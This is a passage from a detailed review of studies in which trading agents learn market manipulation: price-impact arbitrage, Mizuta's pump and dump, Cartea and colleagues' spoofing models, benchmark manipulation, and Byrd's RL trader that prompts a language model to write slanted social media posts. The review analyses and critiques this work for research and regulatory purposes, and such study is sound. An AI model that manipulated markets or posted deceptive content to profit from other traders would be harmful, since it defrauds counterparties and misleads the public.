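Random noise also moves the price at every step. The term κ × v is the cost of immediacy, the price concession the agent makes to trade immediately. It totals κ × v² over the whole trade.

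With δ = 1, impact is proportional and the result is simple. Each trade's permanent impact changes the price of every later trade, so the expected cash contains the product of every pair of trades. Since a round trip adds up to zero, the square of its sum is zero too. That square consists of Σv², the sum of the squared trades, plus twice the sum of all the products, so the products must add up to −Σv²/2. This leaves

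Expected cash = (θ/2 − κ) × Σv²

Every round trip loses money when κ exceeds θ/2. This is also Huberman and Stanzl's condition that the price concession must be at least half the permanent impact.

Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ at 0.0001 and κ at 0.0003, so κ is well above that limit. But they set δ at 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% more. Many small purchases therefore raise the price much more than a few large sales lower it.

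The best plan with one purchase size and one sale size buys about 0.184 units in each of the first 18 steps, 3.30 units in all, and sells 1.10 units in each of the last 3. Its accounts look like this:

- Each purchase lifts the price by 0.000084. Each sale lowers it by 0.000101, only a fifth more, although the sale is six times as large.
- Before the cost of immediacy, the agent buys at an average of 0.00072 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00142 above it. On 3.30 units, the difference earns 0.00232.
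- The cost of immediacy is 0.00127, most of it on the three large sales.
- The expected cash is what remains, about 0.00104.

With δ = 1, the same 21 trades would lose about 0.00106.

Raising κ does not remove this opportunity. If κ were ten times as high, the agent could cut its purchases to about 0.014 units and still make an expected profit of 0.00006. This is Lee's point about squared charges. Halving a trade cuts the charge to a quarter but reduces the gain to only slightly less than half, so a small enough trade is always profitable.

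### How much the agent earned

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested whether RL finds this opportunity better than a conventional method. Their agent trained on 500 round trips. The conventional method had the advantage of starting with the right formulas, so it only needed to estimate θ, κ and δ. It estimated them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each a steady purchase over 21 steps. A numerical optimiser then computed the best round trip for the estimated values.

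For comparison, they included the two-size plan and an unrestricted optimiser, both using the true values. They tested everything on 1,000 new round trips at each of three volatilities. They repeated the estimation procedure 100 times because its results depended heavily on which orders it happened to use.

The table shows average cash in ten-thousandths. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if the true average were zero, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. For the estimated methods, the percentage is the share of the 100 repetitions that met this threshold.

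| Method | Volatility 0.0168 | Volatility 0.003 | Volatility 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-size plan, true values | 32 (p = 0.48) | 14 (p = 0.07) | 13 (p = 0.01) |
| Optimiser, true values | 48 (p = 0.58) | 25 (p = 0.11) | 23 (p = 0.02) |
| Estimated from 500 orders | −5,942 (46%) | −2,562 (34%) | −1,071 (54%) |
| Estimated from 5,000 orders | −4,082 (33%) | 1 (5%) | 13 (36%) |
| RL agent | 11 (p = 0.40) | 5 (p = 0.01) | 5 (p = 0.001) |

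Tsaknaki and colleagues describe more successes than these numbers support. At the middle volatility, only the RL agent clearly made money. They count the two-size plan and the 5,000-order method among the significant successes, but the plan narrowly misses the usual standard for significance, and the 5,000-order method meets it in 5% of repetitions, the rate expected from chance alone. At the lowest volatility, they write that the 500-order method outperformed the agent, but that method lost heavily. They evidently meant the 5,000-order method, which earned more than twice as much as the agent on average.

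At the highest volatility no method earned a significant profit. Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that the noise prevents anyone from exploiting the market, but it is more accurate to say that the noise makes the profit hard to detect. The noise averages out, so the two methods with the true values have the same expected profit at every volatility. The agent's results had a standard deviation of 0.0434 at this level, so detecting a true gain of 0.0005 would take about 30,000 round trips. A real firm might still decide that so small a gain isn't worth so much risk.

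It is also unclear which volatility is realistic. Tsaknaki and colleagues based their figure of 0.0168 on the volatility of Microsoft shares over a whole order lasting 0.39 of a day, but applied it to each of the order's 21 steps. The equivalent volatility per step would be about 0.0037, close to the middle case in which the agent succeeded. However, they scaled the impact coefficients to the same 0.0168, so correcting the volatility alone would not make the market realistic.

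The comparison favours RL in one respect, because the formula for the agent's reward contained the true κ while the optimiser received an unnecessarily noisy estimate. In this market the price paid always differs from the previous price by exactly κ × v, so κ can be calculated without error from a single order. The estimation procedure instead used only each order's average price and total price change. With 500 orders at the highest volatility, its estimate of κ averaged 0.0002 with a standard error of 0.0017. Many estimates must have been negative, and an optimiser that receives a negative κ will trade as much as it can because trading then appears to earn money, which probably explains the huge losses.

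Tsaknaki and colleagues also report 100 repetitions for the estimated methods but none for the agent's test results. They show four training runs with a similar pattern, which is reassuring, but we can't tell from the table how often a newly trained agent would make money.

### Whether the agent discovered the weakness

The agent made 20 purchases and then one large sale, a pattern that resembles a pump and dump. The final sale was required, and the reward may explain much of the rest of the pattern, so the agent may not have discovered the strategy itself.

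The reward printed in the paper is S × v − κ × v², where S is the price. Buying costs money, so a reward equal to the cash flow would start with −S × v, as the paper's definition of cash flow does. With the printed sign, the agent is rewarded for spending money. Tsaknaki and colleagues use the printed formula to explain why the agent buys. They calculate, without using permanent impact, that the reward for a single step is highest at a positive purchase of S/(2κ).

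Because price impact is symmetric, selling first and buying back later has the same expected profit as buying first and selling later. But whether the agent bought or sold first depended on the sign of the price term in the reward.

Because the agent's discount factor of 0.99 gives later trades less weight, the charge for the final sale does not fully offset the credit for the earlier purchases, even when the price doesn't change. Suppose the price stays at 1 and the agent buys one unit in each of 20 steps, then sells all 20. The final sale has only 82% of the weight of the first purchase, so the agent's discounted reward before the cost of immediacy is about 1.85, although it has made no money. If the signs of the credit and the charge are reversed, selling first earns the same reward. Discounting could therefore produce both patterns even in a market where the agent's trades had no effect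 on prices.

The size of the trades is better evidence of learning. At each volatility, the spread of the agent's test results matches what steady purchases of about 0.048 units a step would produce. Such purchases have an expected profit of 0.00045, close to the reported 0.0005. The highest expected profit from steady purchases over 20 steps is 0.00051, at about 0.070 units a step. Buying the maximum allowed, 15 units a step, would have lost about 28 per round trip, so something in training brought the agent's trades down to a profitable size.

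The reward formula printed in the paper seems unlikely to have produced this result. If the price starts near 1, as the volatility figures suggest, the formula favours trades of several units or more, so the program may have computed the reward differently. Trading at a profitable size also does not prove that the agent discovered the strategy, because in this market any steady purchase below about 0.137 units a step makes money on average. An agent that leaned slightly towards buying and had learned only that trading is expensive would also have profited.

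Tsaknaki and colleagues could distinguish between these explanations by training the same agent with δ = 1, where every round trip loses money, and checking whether it still buys for 20 steps. They do not report such a control run. Their experiment shows that an RL agent without the impact formulas can finish training with a profitable dynamic arbitrage, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent got there by learning how its trades move prices.

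### How realistic the exploitable market is

An exponent of 0.1 is far below the 0.6 that Gatheral cites and the 0.489 that Sato and Kanazawa measured for whole orders in Tokyo. If δ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the best plan with one purchase size and one sale size would earn about 0.00006, roughly a twentieth of what it earns at 0.1. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite studies that found a concave curve for individual trades, which supports the general shape but not the value of 0.1.

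The other strong assumption is that price impact never fades. In a talk on nonlinear price impact, Schied lists as an empirical fact that impact is mainly transient. In the simulated market, the two-size plan ends with no holdings but leaves the price 0.0012 higher than before. After a hundred repetitions the price would be 0.12 higher, or 12% if it started at 1, and no other trader would have sold to take advantage of the rise.

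Still, the opportunity might remain even if price impact fades. With δ at 0.1 and γ at 0.4, Gatheral's sum is only 0.5, so buying slowly and selling fast would still be profitable. The very low exponent is probably the more important of the two assumptions.

The simulated market also has no bid-ask spread, and adding one would probably have a larger effect than either change. The earlier example book has a spread of 61 cents on a price of about $585, or 0.1%. If the simulated price starts at 1, the same percentage spread would cost the agent about 0.001 per round trip, more than twice what it earned. The most heavily traded shares have much narrower spreads, so this would not rule out the strategy everywhere. To use it in a real market, an agent would need to find strongly curved price impact and a tight spread together, which is an unusual combination.

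### A pump and dump that needs other traders

In an older experiment, profit depends on how simulated traders react, not on a price formula. In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) asked whether a program could find market manipulation when its builder had not intended it. Mizuta used a genetic algorithm rather than RL. This algorithm starts with many random candidates, keeps the most successful, and combines and randomly changes them to produce the next generation.

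Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each one to buy one share, sell one share, or do nothing. Mizuta ran each list in an artificial market with 900 other traders and scored it by its profit. In each generation, the 400 most profitable of the 10,000 lists passed unchanged into the next. The search ran for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations.

Following that list, the program bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. It then bought much less, but the price kept rising because the other traders had noticed the trend and joined in. Finally, it sold over a long period at prices well above those it had paid. The strategy made the market more volatile than it was without the program, although there was no crisis to amplify.

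Mizuta then ran the same search in a market where the program's trades did not move prices, as when an agent trains on recorded data. The winning list mostly bought while the price was below the asset's fundamental value, and the pump and dump disappeared. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, so this control, which the RL experiment lacks, shows that the pump and dump came from the program's effect on the market.

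Mizuta also constrained the search less than many experiments do, neither supplying a manipulative action nor requiring the program to finish with no shares. Any shares left at the end counted at their fundamental value, so the program could have earned money just by buying below that value and holding.

But Mizuta did build in the weakness that the program exploited. Each simulated trader predicts the price from the asset's fundamental value, the recent price trend and random noise. Mizuta drew the weight on the trend at random from 0 to 100, and the other two weights from 0 to 1. A trader with average weights therefore puts about 98% of the total weight on the trend. Such traders will chase almost any price rise, including one created by a single buyer. To check realism, Mizuta showed that the market reproduces two features of real prices, frequent extreme moves and clustered volatility.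 Markets with much weaker trend-following might pass the same check, so it does not justify these weights.

A bigger difference between this program and a trading agent is that Mizuta used the same random numbers in every run, so the other traders behaved identically except where the program's own trades changed the market. The winning list did not have to observe prices or react to anything. The algorithm could improve it by replaying the same day millions of times, which no trader can do. On a day with different random numbers, the list might buy and sell at the wrong times.

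Mizuta acknowledges that the program cannot be tested on new data but argues that this does not matter, since the aim was to find out whether such a discovery is possible. A single success is enough to show that, and Mizuta concludes that regulators may need to make builders responsible for preventing manipulation. But Mizuta ran the complete search only once, and an agent in a live market would need a policy that recognises when other traders are ready to follow a trend and still works when their behaviour changes from day to day.

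## Learning to spoof: conditions measured in real order books

Spoofing can be cheaper than a pump and dump, which requires real purchases, because the misleading orders may never trade. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023) studied when a trading agent would learn to spoof. They built a mathematical model of a market maker, measured its main probabilities in Nasdaq data, and worked out when spoofing is the policy that earns the most reward. They did not run an agent on a real exchange.

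### Why a misleading order can pay

Spoofing works only if other traders respond to the orders waiting in the book. Cartea and colleagues looked for such a response in six large stocks in April 2023. They compared the number of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask:

Imbalance = (bid volume − ask volume) / (bid volume + ask volume)

They called the book buy-heavy when this figure was above 1/3, which means that the bid volume was more than twice the ask volume. Below −1/3 the book was sell-heavy, and in between it was neutral. These are the results for Apple:

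| Apple, April 2023 | Sell-heavy | Neutral | Buy-heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy market orders per second | 0.060 | 0.176 | 0.525 |
| Sell market orders per second | 0.606 | 0.179 | 0.058 |
| Chance that a sell limit order fills within a second | 10.5% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| Chance that a buy limit order fills within a second | 22.0% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

Buy market orders arrived almost nine times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one. They were also smaller, averaging 62 shares instead of 146, so shares bought per second rose less than fourfold. Still, anyone who wants to sell with a limit order is better off in a buy-heavy book, and a trader can create one by placing a large buy order and soon cancelling it.

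Cartea and colleagues estimated the chances in the last two rows by adding a hypothetical one-share order to the end of the queue and checking whether real trades would have reached it. The effect of the tilt varied between stocks. A sell order in Cisco was four times as likely to fill within a second in a buy-heavy book as in a sell-heavy one, while a sell order in Microsoft was only 25% more likely to do so.

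Almost all of these tilts presumably came from genuine orders, which limits what the data can show about spoofing. Good news about a company can bring both more waiting buy orders and more buyers who trade immediately. A fake order adds only to the waiting orders, so its effect on other traders is probably weaker than the table suggests, though the data don't show how much weaker.

### A market maker with seven actions

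The agent in the model observes two things at each step: its inventory, which is negative if it has sold more than it owns, and whether the book is buy-heavy, neutral or sell-heavy. It can place a small buy or sell limit order, place a large buy or sell limit order, buy or sell one share with a market order, or do nothing. Before the next step, it cancels any limit order that has not filled. Its reward is

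Reward = change in wealth − α × inventory²

A filled limit order earns half the bid-ask spread, and a market order costs half the spread. The inventory penalty represents the risk of holding shares while their price moves. The higher α is, the harder the agent tries to return to zero inventory.

Cartea and colleagues define spoofing as a sequence in which the agent places a large limit order on one side of the book and, at the next step, a limit order on the other side. No single action is manipulative, but an agent can learn the sequence if it earns the most reward, even though nobody listed spoofing as an option.

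Cartea and colleagues assume that at most one share of the large order can fill, so it immediately earns no more than the small order and adds only the tilt. García Arenas (2025), in *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, a doctoral thesis with a later version of the model, points out that a market maker who was not manipulating the book would never use the large order. The researchers therefore gave the agent the order it needs for spoofing, and it only has to discover the sequence of actions.

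### One sequence from start to finish

Suppose the agent holds two Apple shares, the book is sell-heavy, and each step lasts a second.

1. The agent places a large buy order at the best bid, although it would prefer to hold fewer shares. There is a 22% chance that one share of the order fills. The agent cancels the rest.
2. The book is now buy-heavy. Cartea and colleagues assume this, on the grounds that other traders react to the large order with a delay.
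3. The agent offers one share at the best ask. In a buy-heavy book, the offer has a 19.1% chance of filling. Without the large order, the book would have been buy-heavy only 21% of the time, and the average chance of a sale would have been 13.2%.

An honest agent could instead offer a share for sale in both seconds. It would sell 0.24 shares on average, compared with 0.19 for the spoofing agent, so spoofing reduces inventory more slowly over these two seconds. Spoofing earns more because the large buy order may also fill. The spoofing agent makes 0.41 trades on average, counting both buys and sells, and each earns about 0.58 cents, half the average spread. Its expected earnings are therefore 0.24 cents, compared with 0.14 cents for the honest agent.

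Much of the difference comes from trading on both sides, which is ordinary market making. A small buy order followed by a small sell order would bring 0.35 expected trades, and the tilt adds only the remaining 0.06.

Whether spoofing beats honest selling depends on α. If α is 0.01 cents, the spoofing agent's larger inventory adds about 0.03 cents in penalties, less than the 0.10 cents gained by spoofing. If α is ten times as high, the extra penalty is 0.25 cents and honest selling is better. This calculation ignores everything after the second step, but it shows why an agent that tolerates inventory has more reason to spoof.

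### When spoofing is the best policy

The main theorem in the 2023 paper rests on two conditions, which Cartea and colleagues call C1 and C2:

- C1: in a buy-heavy book, a sell limit order is more likely to fill than a buy limit order.
- C2: in a sell-heavy book, a buy limit order is more likely to fill than a sell limit order.

They also assume that a sell order's chance of filling rises as the book goes from sell-heavy through neutral to buy-heavy, and that a buy order's chance falls. If all these assumptions hold, the best policy includes spoofing for some range of α. An agent that holds shares starts the sequence in a sell-heavy book, and one that owes shares starts it in a buy-heavy book. In a neutral book, at least one of the two starts it.

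In type I spoofing, the large order does not fill and the agent sells from its original inventory. In type II, one share of the large order fills and the agent then sells from a larger inventory. The agent is often better off with a fill, because it can quickly sell the share it bought in the tilted book. In an Amazon example with five-second steps, spoofing was optimal only at values of α for which the agent was better off if the large order filled. For Cisco, an agent with a low α was better off with a fill, but one with a somewhat higher α was not.

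García Arenas therefore calls the whole pattern quote-based manipulation and reserves "spoofing" for cases in which the agent would prefer that the large order not fill. By that definition, the Amazon example is not spoofing, although other traders receive the same misleading signal whether or not the agent wants the order to fill.

Cartea and colleagues prove that an agent with a high enough α never spoofs when it has an inventory to reduce, and that spoofing also disappears as the spread approaches zero. Both results follow from the reward. Every gain or cost of a trade is half the spread, and every penalty is proportional to α, so doubling both the spread and α would double all rewards and leave the best policy unchanged. The best policy therefore depends only on the ratio of α to the spread. If the spread halves and the chances of a fill stay the same, the range of α that leads to spoofing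 halves too. With a very narrow spread, a limit order earns almost nothing, and an agent that wants to sell can use a market order at almost no cost. But spreads in the most liquid stocks can hardly narrow further. The average spread in Cisco was 1.005 ticks, and a tick is the smallest price difference the exchange allows.

### The Nasdaq test

Cartea and colleagues checked the conditions for Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla, using time steps of five seconds, one second and half a second. C1 and C2 held in all 18 combinations of stock and time step. They conclude that Nasdaq's market conditions are conducive to learning to spoof.

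That result describes the best policy in the model for some values of α. The conditions don't show how wide that range of values is or whether real market makers fall inside it. They are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing could still be optimal in a market that doesn't meet them.

Besides C1 and C2, the theorem in García Arenas's thesis requires that a large order be likely enough to tilt the book, and that a sell order's chance of filling in a buy-heavy book be close to a buy order's chance in a sell-heavy one. The thesis reports that the closeness condition fails for Microsoft at half a second. Recalculating it from the probabilities in the thesis shows that it also fails for Microsoft at one second and Apple at half a second. The stricter theorem therefore covers at most 15 of the 18 combinations.

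### Two market makers at once

Cartea and colleagues also simulated two market makers in the same stock, one with an α ten times as high as the other's. They first computed each agent's best policy as if it were trading alone. Then they let the two trade together, either with those policies fixed or after further training by Q-learning, and counted how many spoofing sequences each agent completed in 50 steps.

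The published figures for each agent alone appear to be in the wrong columns. In all 18 combinations, the figure listed for the more tolerant agent starting with no inventory is within 0.21 sequences of the figure listed for the less tolerant agent starting with four shares. Two different agents in different positions are unlikely to agree so closely. The figures make sense if the row lists all of one agent's results and then all of the other's, while the headings alternate between the two agents. The table below assumes that the results are grouped by agent in this way.

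| Amazon, one-second steps | Alone | Together, fixed policies | Together, after Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less tolerant agent, both start at zero | 25.2 | 27.0 | 22.5 |
| More tolerant agent, both start at zero | 29.3 | 29.6 | 29.2 |
| Less tolerant agent, both start with four shares | 14.9 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| More tolerant agent, both start with four shares | 18.5 | 19.0 | 19.3 |

Cartea and colleagues write that a second market maker reduces spoofing when both start with the same inventory and fixed policies. But if the columns in their table are in the likely order, spoofing rises slightly.

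Q-learning had a clearer effect. The less tolerant agent spoofed less, while the more tolerant one spoofed about as much as before. In Cisco, with one-second steps and four shares each at the start, the less tolerant agent stopped spoofing. Cartea and colleagues describe this as learning to coordinate, since one agent can benefit from a tilt that the other has created. "Coordinate" may be too strong, because neither agent could see the other's inventory. Each may only have learned how often the book was already tilted. Either way, if one firm's agent places the large order and another's makes the sale, neither firm's records contain the whole sequence.

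This is the only part of the study in which agents learned by trial and error. Their Q-learning tables started with values from the computed policies, which already included spoofing, so the agents did not discover it through learning.

### What the result takes for granted

The theorem applies to an agent that reaches the best policy. That is an undemanding assumption in this model, because a Q-learning table has only 213 entries if inventory runs from −5 to 5, as in the paper's main charts. Real trading programs are far more complicated. Cartea and colleagues cite the Dutch regulator's survey, in which firms' algorithms used between 100 and 1,000 inputs. There is no general guarantee that a neural network with so many inputs will find the best policy. Experimenting in a live market would also be expensive. In the two-agent simulation, each agent's exploration schedule implied about 100,000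 random actions, which would take more than four trading days at one a second.

A firm would therefore probably train its agent in a simulator. The agent could learn to spoof there only if somebody had programmed the other traders to respond to its orders, so a replay of recorded orders would not work.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tilt lasts. In the main version of the 2023 model, the book is certain to be tilted when the agent offers a share for sale, even though the agent has already cancelled its large order. Genuine tilts were much less durable. When Apple's book was buy-heavy, it was buy-heavy a second later 43% of the time. After five seconds the figure was 32%, hardly more than the 29% for a book that started neutral.

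Cartea and colleagues defend the assumption by noting that when the book is buy-heavy, other traders add more buy orders than sell orders, measured in shares. But those traders also cancel more buy orders. In the published averages, after subtracting cancellations, the sell side gained more shares than the buy side in all six stocks. For Apple, the sell side gained about 115 shares a second and the buy side about 36. This suggests that other traders tend to bring the book back into balance.

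The researchers relax this assumption by allowing the large order to fail some of the time. Their proof still requires the cancelled order to leave the book buy-heavy more often than a genuinely buy-heavy book stays that way. The order would have to succeed more than 60% of the time for Apple at one-second steps, and more than 94% for Cisco, where genuine imbalances lasted in 76% of cases. Cartea and colleagues acknowledge that in Cisco and Intel, spoofing may stop being optimal unless the large order almost always works.

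Part of this difficulty comes from allowing the agent only one order at a time. A real spoofer can leave the large order in the book while the genuine one waits on the other side, as *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2024) describes. The tilt then doesn't have to outlast the large order. An agent that could hold both orders might find spoofing more profitable than the model implies, but the published theorem does not cover that case.

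Limiting fills to one share also favours spoofing. With average queues, tilting a neutral Apple book takes an order of about 620 shares. If the whole order filled, the agent would earn about $3.60 from the spread, but even the more tolerant of the two market makers would incur a penalty of about $3.80 per step until it sold the shares. A complete fill may be rare within half a second, but an average of 1,217 Apple shares changed hands in five seconds. García Arenas allowed two shares to fill and found that manipulation was still optimal in simulations of Amazon and Cisco, but two shares is far fewer than 620.

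The model also leaves out the link between the tilt and the next price change. García Arenas argues that including it would make manipulation more attractive, because a fake buy order that raised the price would let the agent sell for more. That is plausible for a fake tilt, but the agent in the example starts with a buy order in a genuinely sell-heavy book, where the price is more likely to fall. If the order fills, the agent may lose more on the share than it earns from the spread.

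Other changes to the model matter less. The agent still spoofed when trading ended after 30 steps. The thesis also finds manipulation when the asset's price has a trend and when the agent can choose among three price levels.

### Spoofing as a ready-made action

These models include no fines or investigations for spoofing. When Cartea and colleagues write that a spoof order gets "caught out", they mean only that it fills. The less tolerant Amazon agent, trading alone from zero inventory, completed about one spoofing sequence every two seconds. Prosecutors have charged human traders with spoofing, so a real firm would have to consider the consequences of detection.

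An older model, in *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015), does include such a cost. A trader wants to build up holdings of two contracts in a rising market, which is represented as a small grid. Each cell stands for a level of investment growth, and one blocked cell stands for a contract that is hard to trade. The trader can move honestly, do nothing, or choose a manipulative version of each move, which may shift the blocked cell out of the way.

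Here the researchers included spoofing as an available action, so the trader only has to work out when to use it. The program does not learn from experience either, because it finds the best policy by value iteration, a calculation that uses the known rules of the grid. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues say they chose grids in which manipulation could be optimal, and that it might not be in others. When honest and manipulative moves cost the same, spoofing was among the best actions in most cells. From one of these cells, the trader reached the goal in two moves by spoofing and in four by trading honestly.

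The researchers then raised the reward deduction for every manipulative move from 1 to 4.53, and only honest moves remained optimal. The figure makes sense if reaching the goal earns 1 at every later step. With their discount factor of 0.95, the honest route is then worth 12.58, and the spoofing route is worth 17.10 minus the deduction, so spoofing loses its advantage at a deduction of about 4.52. Spoofing remained optimal in some cells even when the researchers made it so unreliable that it shifted the blocked cell only 10% of the time.

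In this model, the trader pays the fine every time it spoofs, but real penalties are uncertain. If regulators caught one spoof in a hundred, the fine would have to be a hundred times as large to deter a trader who cared only about the average result. The agent must also encounter the penalty in training, or it has no reason to avoid spoofing. Byrd has since trained an agent not to spoof.

### Whether other traders would stop reading the book

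If an agent spoofed as often as the market makers in the simulation, other traders might learn to ignore large orders, which would change the fill probabilities that Cartea and colleagues measured. García Arenas acknowledges this and suggests measuring the probabilities again after traders have adapted, but does not model how they adapt.

*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang, Hoang and colleagues, 2021) studies spoofing in a simulated market with two kinds of ordinary trader. One kind ignores the order book and sets its prices from its own estimate of the asset's value. The other also uses recent orders to estimate how likely an offer is to trade at each price. The study then adds a spoofer that follows a fixed strategy of keeping large buy orders one price step below the best bid. Because the spoofer does not learn, the results are evidence about the traders it targets, not about whether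 an agent would discover spoofing.

In a range of simulated markets without a spoofer, traders who could choose whether to learn from the order book preferred to do so, which made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. Learning from the book also made them vulnerable, because a spoofer could push prices in the direction it wanted. The spoofer could not exploit traders who ignored the book.

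Wang and colleagues then let the ordinary traders choose their strategies again with the spoofer present. Fewer used the order book, but some still did because it remained useful despite the false orders. The market settled into a state where spoofing still worked and total gains from trade were lower than without the spoofer.

This makes it less likely that adaptation alone would remove the weakness. But the traders could choose only from a limited set of strategies, and real firms might learn to recognise suspicious orders while still using the rest of the book. They would also need to look beyond the best prices, because the spoofer's orders sat one step below the best bid, where the imbalance formula that Cartea and colleagues used would not count them.

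## Simulated agents that profit from benchmarks, social media and other traders' orders

In Wang and colleagues' spoofing simulation, the spoofer followed a fixed strategy and its targets could adapt. In most simulations of other harmful strategies, an agent learns while the traders around it hardly change. Researchers have built such agents to move a benchmark, write social media posts and trade around another trader's large order. Other researchers let several profit-seeking agents learn at the same time to see whether they stop competing.

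### A contract that pays when the price moves

A financial benchmark is a published number, such as an interest rate or an average price, that contracts use to settle payments. LIBOR, an interest rate used in more than $300 trillion of loans, was easy to distort because banks reported the figures themselves. A benchmark calculated from real trades is harder to manipulate, but a trader can still move it by trading at distorted prices.

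*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulates a market in which one security trades through a limit order book for 10,000 time steps. The security's underlying value fluctuates around 100,000. Ten background traders and one manipulator each arrive at random, about 50 times, and offer to buy or sell one unit each time. No trader can own or owe more than 10 units. The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which is the total paid divided by the number of units traded.

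The manipulator also holds a contract that depends on this benchmark:

Total payoff = payoff from trading + contract size × benchmark

The contract size is 40 if the manipulator gains from a higher benchmark and −40 if it gains from a lower one.

A manipulator can profit by taking a loss in the market. Suppose 30 units would have traded at 100,000 each, and the manipulator pays 100,600 for five of them.

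- It overpays by 5 × 600 = 3,000.
- The extra 3,000, spread over 30 units, raises the benchmark by 100.
- The contract gains 40 × 100 = 4,000, so the manipulator is 1,000 better off.

If 60 units had traded, the benchmark would have risen by only 50 and the contract would have gained 2,000, less than the cost. When the manipulator changes only the prices of its own trades, the scheme is profitable if the contract is larger than the number of units traded. It can also be profitable in a busier market if the manipulator's high bids lead other people to trade at higher prices.

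If the reward excludes the contract, the same purchases lose 3,000, so the best amount to overpay is zero. The agent then has no motive to move the benchmark, although it might still profit from its market impact in another way, such as a pump and dump. A firm could also include the contract in the reward without thinking about manipulation, by rewarding its agent for the value of the firm's whole portfolio when that happens to contain the contract.

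In the 2019 study, Shearer and colleagues wrote the manipulator's strategy themselves rather than having it learn one. The strategy shifts all its offers by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the value of its contract. They looked for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no trader gains by switching to another available strategy. The manipulator could choose a shift of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, and every market setting had an equilibrium in which it chose 2,500. When the manipulator gains from a higher benchmark, a shift of 2,500 means bidding 1,500 to 2,500 more than a unit is worth to it.

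*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added manipulators that learned their strategies through deep RL. These agents had to learn how to price their orders and how large a market loss was worth accepting. But the researchers gave them a motive to manipulate the benchmark by including it in their payoff, so the result is less surprising than Mizuta's pump and dump, which emerged from a score based on trading profit alone.

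In the example, the sellers who trade with the manipulator receive 3,000 more than they otherwise would, while whoever holds the other side of the contract loses 4,000. Shearer and colleagues found the same pattern in their market, where the background traders gained from the manipulation. Total gains from trading, including the manipulator's, fell, but the manipulator's contract more than made up for the drop in its own trading gains. An exchange that waits for complaints from its own traders could therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

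### A trader that writes social media posts

The classic pump and dump relies on false claims, which a trading program can now produce with a language model. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, connected an RL trader to a language model and let the trader post to a simulated social media feed.

The simulated market replays every Nasdaq order for nine securities on five days, and the agent's own orders pass through the same exchange. About every 30 seconds, the agent chooses two numbers. The first sets how many shares to buy or sell, within a position limit of 1,000 shares long or short. The second, between −1 and 1, sets the tone of a social media post. A program converts this second number into a phrase such as "extremely negative" and prompts Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, to write about the stock in that tone. The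 reward is the percentage change in the value of the agent's portfolio since its last action. The agent learns with TD3, a refinement of DDPG that uses two critics instead of one, which makes it less likely to overestimate the value of an action.

The target is a sentiment trader. About once a minute, it reads a sample of recent posts, uses another language model to classify each as positive, neutral or negative, and trades in the direction of the overall sentiment. Most of the posts come from a feed that Byrd generated beforehand from the historical orders. The sentiment trader follows fixed rules and does not learn to discount posts.

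These are the average profits per one-hour session across the nine securities, calculated from the published results:

| Experiment | RL agent | Sentiment trader |
|---|---|---|
| Each trades alone | $518 | $11 |
| Both trade, the agent does not post | $533 | −$17 |
| Both trade, the agent posts | $803 | −$20 |

Posting coincided with a 50% rise in the agent's profit. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to control the tone of its posts so that the sentiment trader would trade in ways that helped the agent. Nobody had told the agent to do this, or what the second number did.

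The evidence for this is suggestive but fairly weak. Profits varied so much between sessions that the standard error of the $270 difference would be about $200 if all 180 trials in each experiment were independent. Both experiments used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might be more precise, but Byrd does not report one. The median profit rose for eight of the nine securities, which offers some support.

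The source of the agent's extra $270 is also unclear. The sentiment trader lost only about $2.50 more per session when the agent posted, so most of the gain must have come from the replayed orders. Perhaps the sentiment trader moved the price and the agent then traded with historical offers at the new level. Real traders could have cancelled or moved those offers.

Byrd reports profits but does not show whether the posts turned positive when the agent had shares to sell. An agent that posted in a random tone would have been a useful control. If that agent's profits also rose, the gain would have come from disturbing the sentiment trader rather than from learned manipulation.

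All the results with two traders come from the hour the agent trained on. When Byrd tested the agent alone on a later half hour of the same day, its average profit was about $20. Even allowing for the shorter session, most of what it had learned was specific to the training hour. It is unknown whether the agent could use posts to its advantage on a new day.

The designer supplied the tone control, the language model and a trader who believes the feed, so the agent at most learned when to use them. A firm might still build the same parts for an innocent reason, such as letting a trading system publish market commentary, and then reward the whole system for profit.

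### A market maker that knows a large order is coming

In *When AI Trading Agents Compete*, Jafree, Jain and Firoozye (2025) trained an RL market maker against a metaorder, a large order that an institution splits into pieces.

Their reactive simulation of an order book uses a Hawkes process, a random process where each event makes further events more likely for a while, so trading arrives in bursts, as in real markets. The market maker can place and cancel limit orders at the best bid and ask. One neural network determines whether it acts, and another selects the action. The simulation charges a 0.01% fee when the market maker closes a position, to prevent unrealistic round trips that cost nothing.

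The large trader buys or sells about one unit a second, which is about 5% of the volume that would trade without it. It uses limit orders where it can and switches to market orders if it falls behind schedule.

The researchers gave the market maker an extra input that was 1 during a large purchase, −1 during a large sale and 0 otherwise. It therefore only had to learn how to use this information and did not have to detect the metaorder itself, which is the hardest part of the task in a real market.

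The results below come from 20 test sessions for each side. The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the variability of returns. Slippage is the large trader's extra cost, in hundredths of a percent, compared with the price when it started trading.

| | Large purchase | Large sale |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio before the order | 39.6 | 38.2 |
| Market maker's Sharpe ratio during the order | 150.4 | −5.0 |
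| Large trader's slippage without the market maker | 7.05 | 10.36 |
| Large trader's slippage with the market maker | 0.24 | 2.31 |

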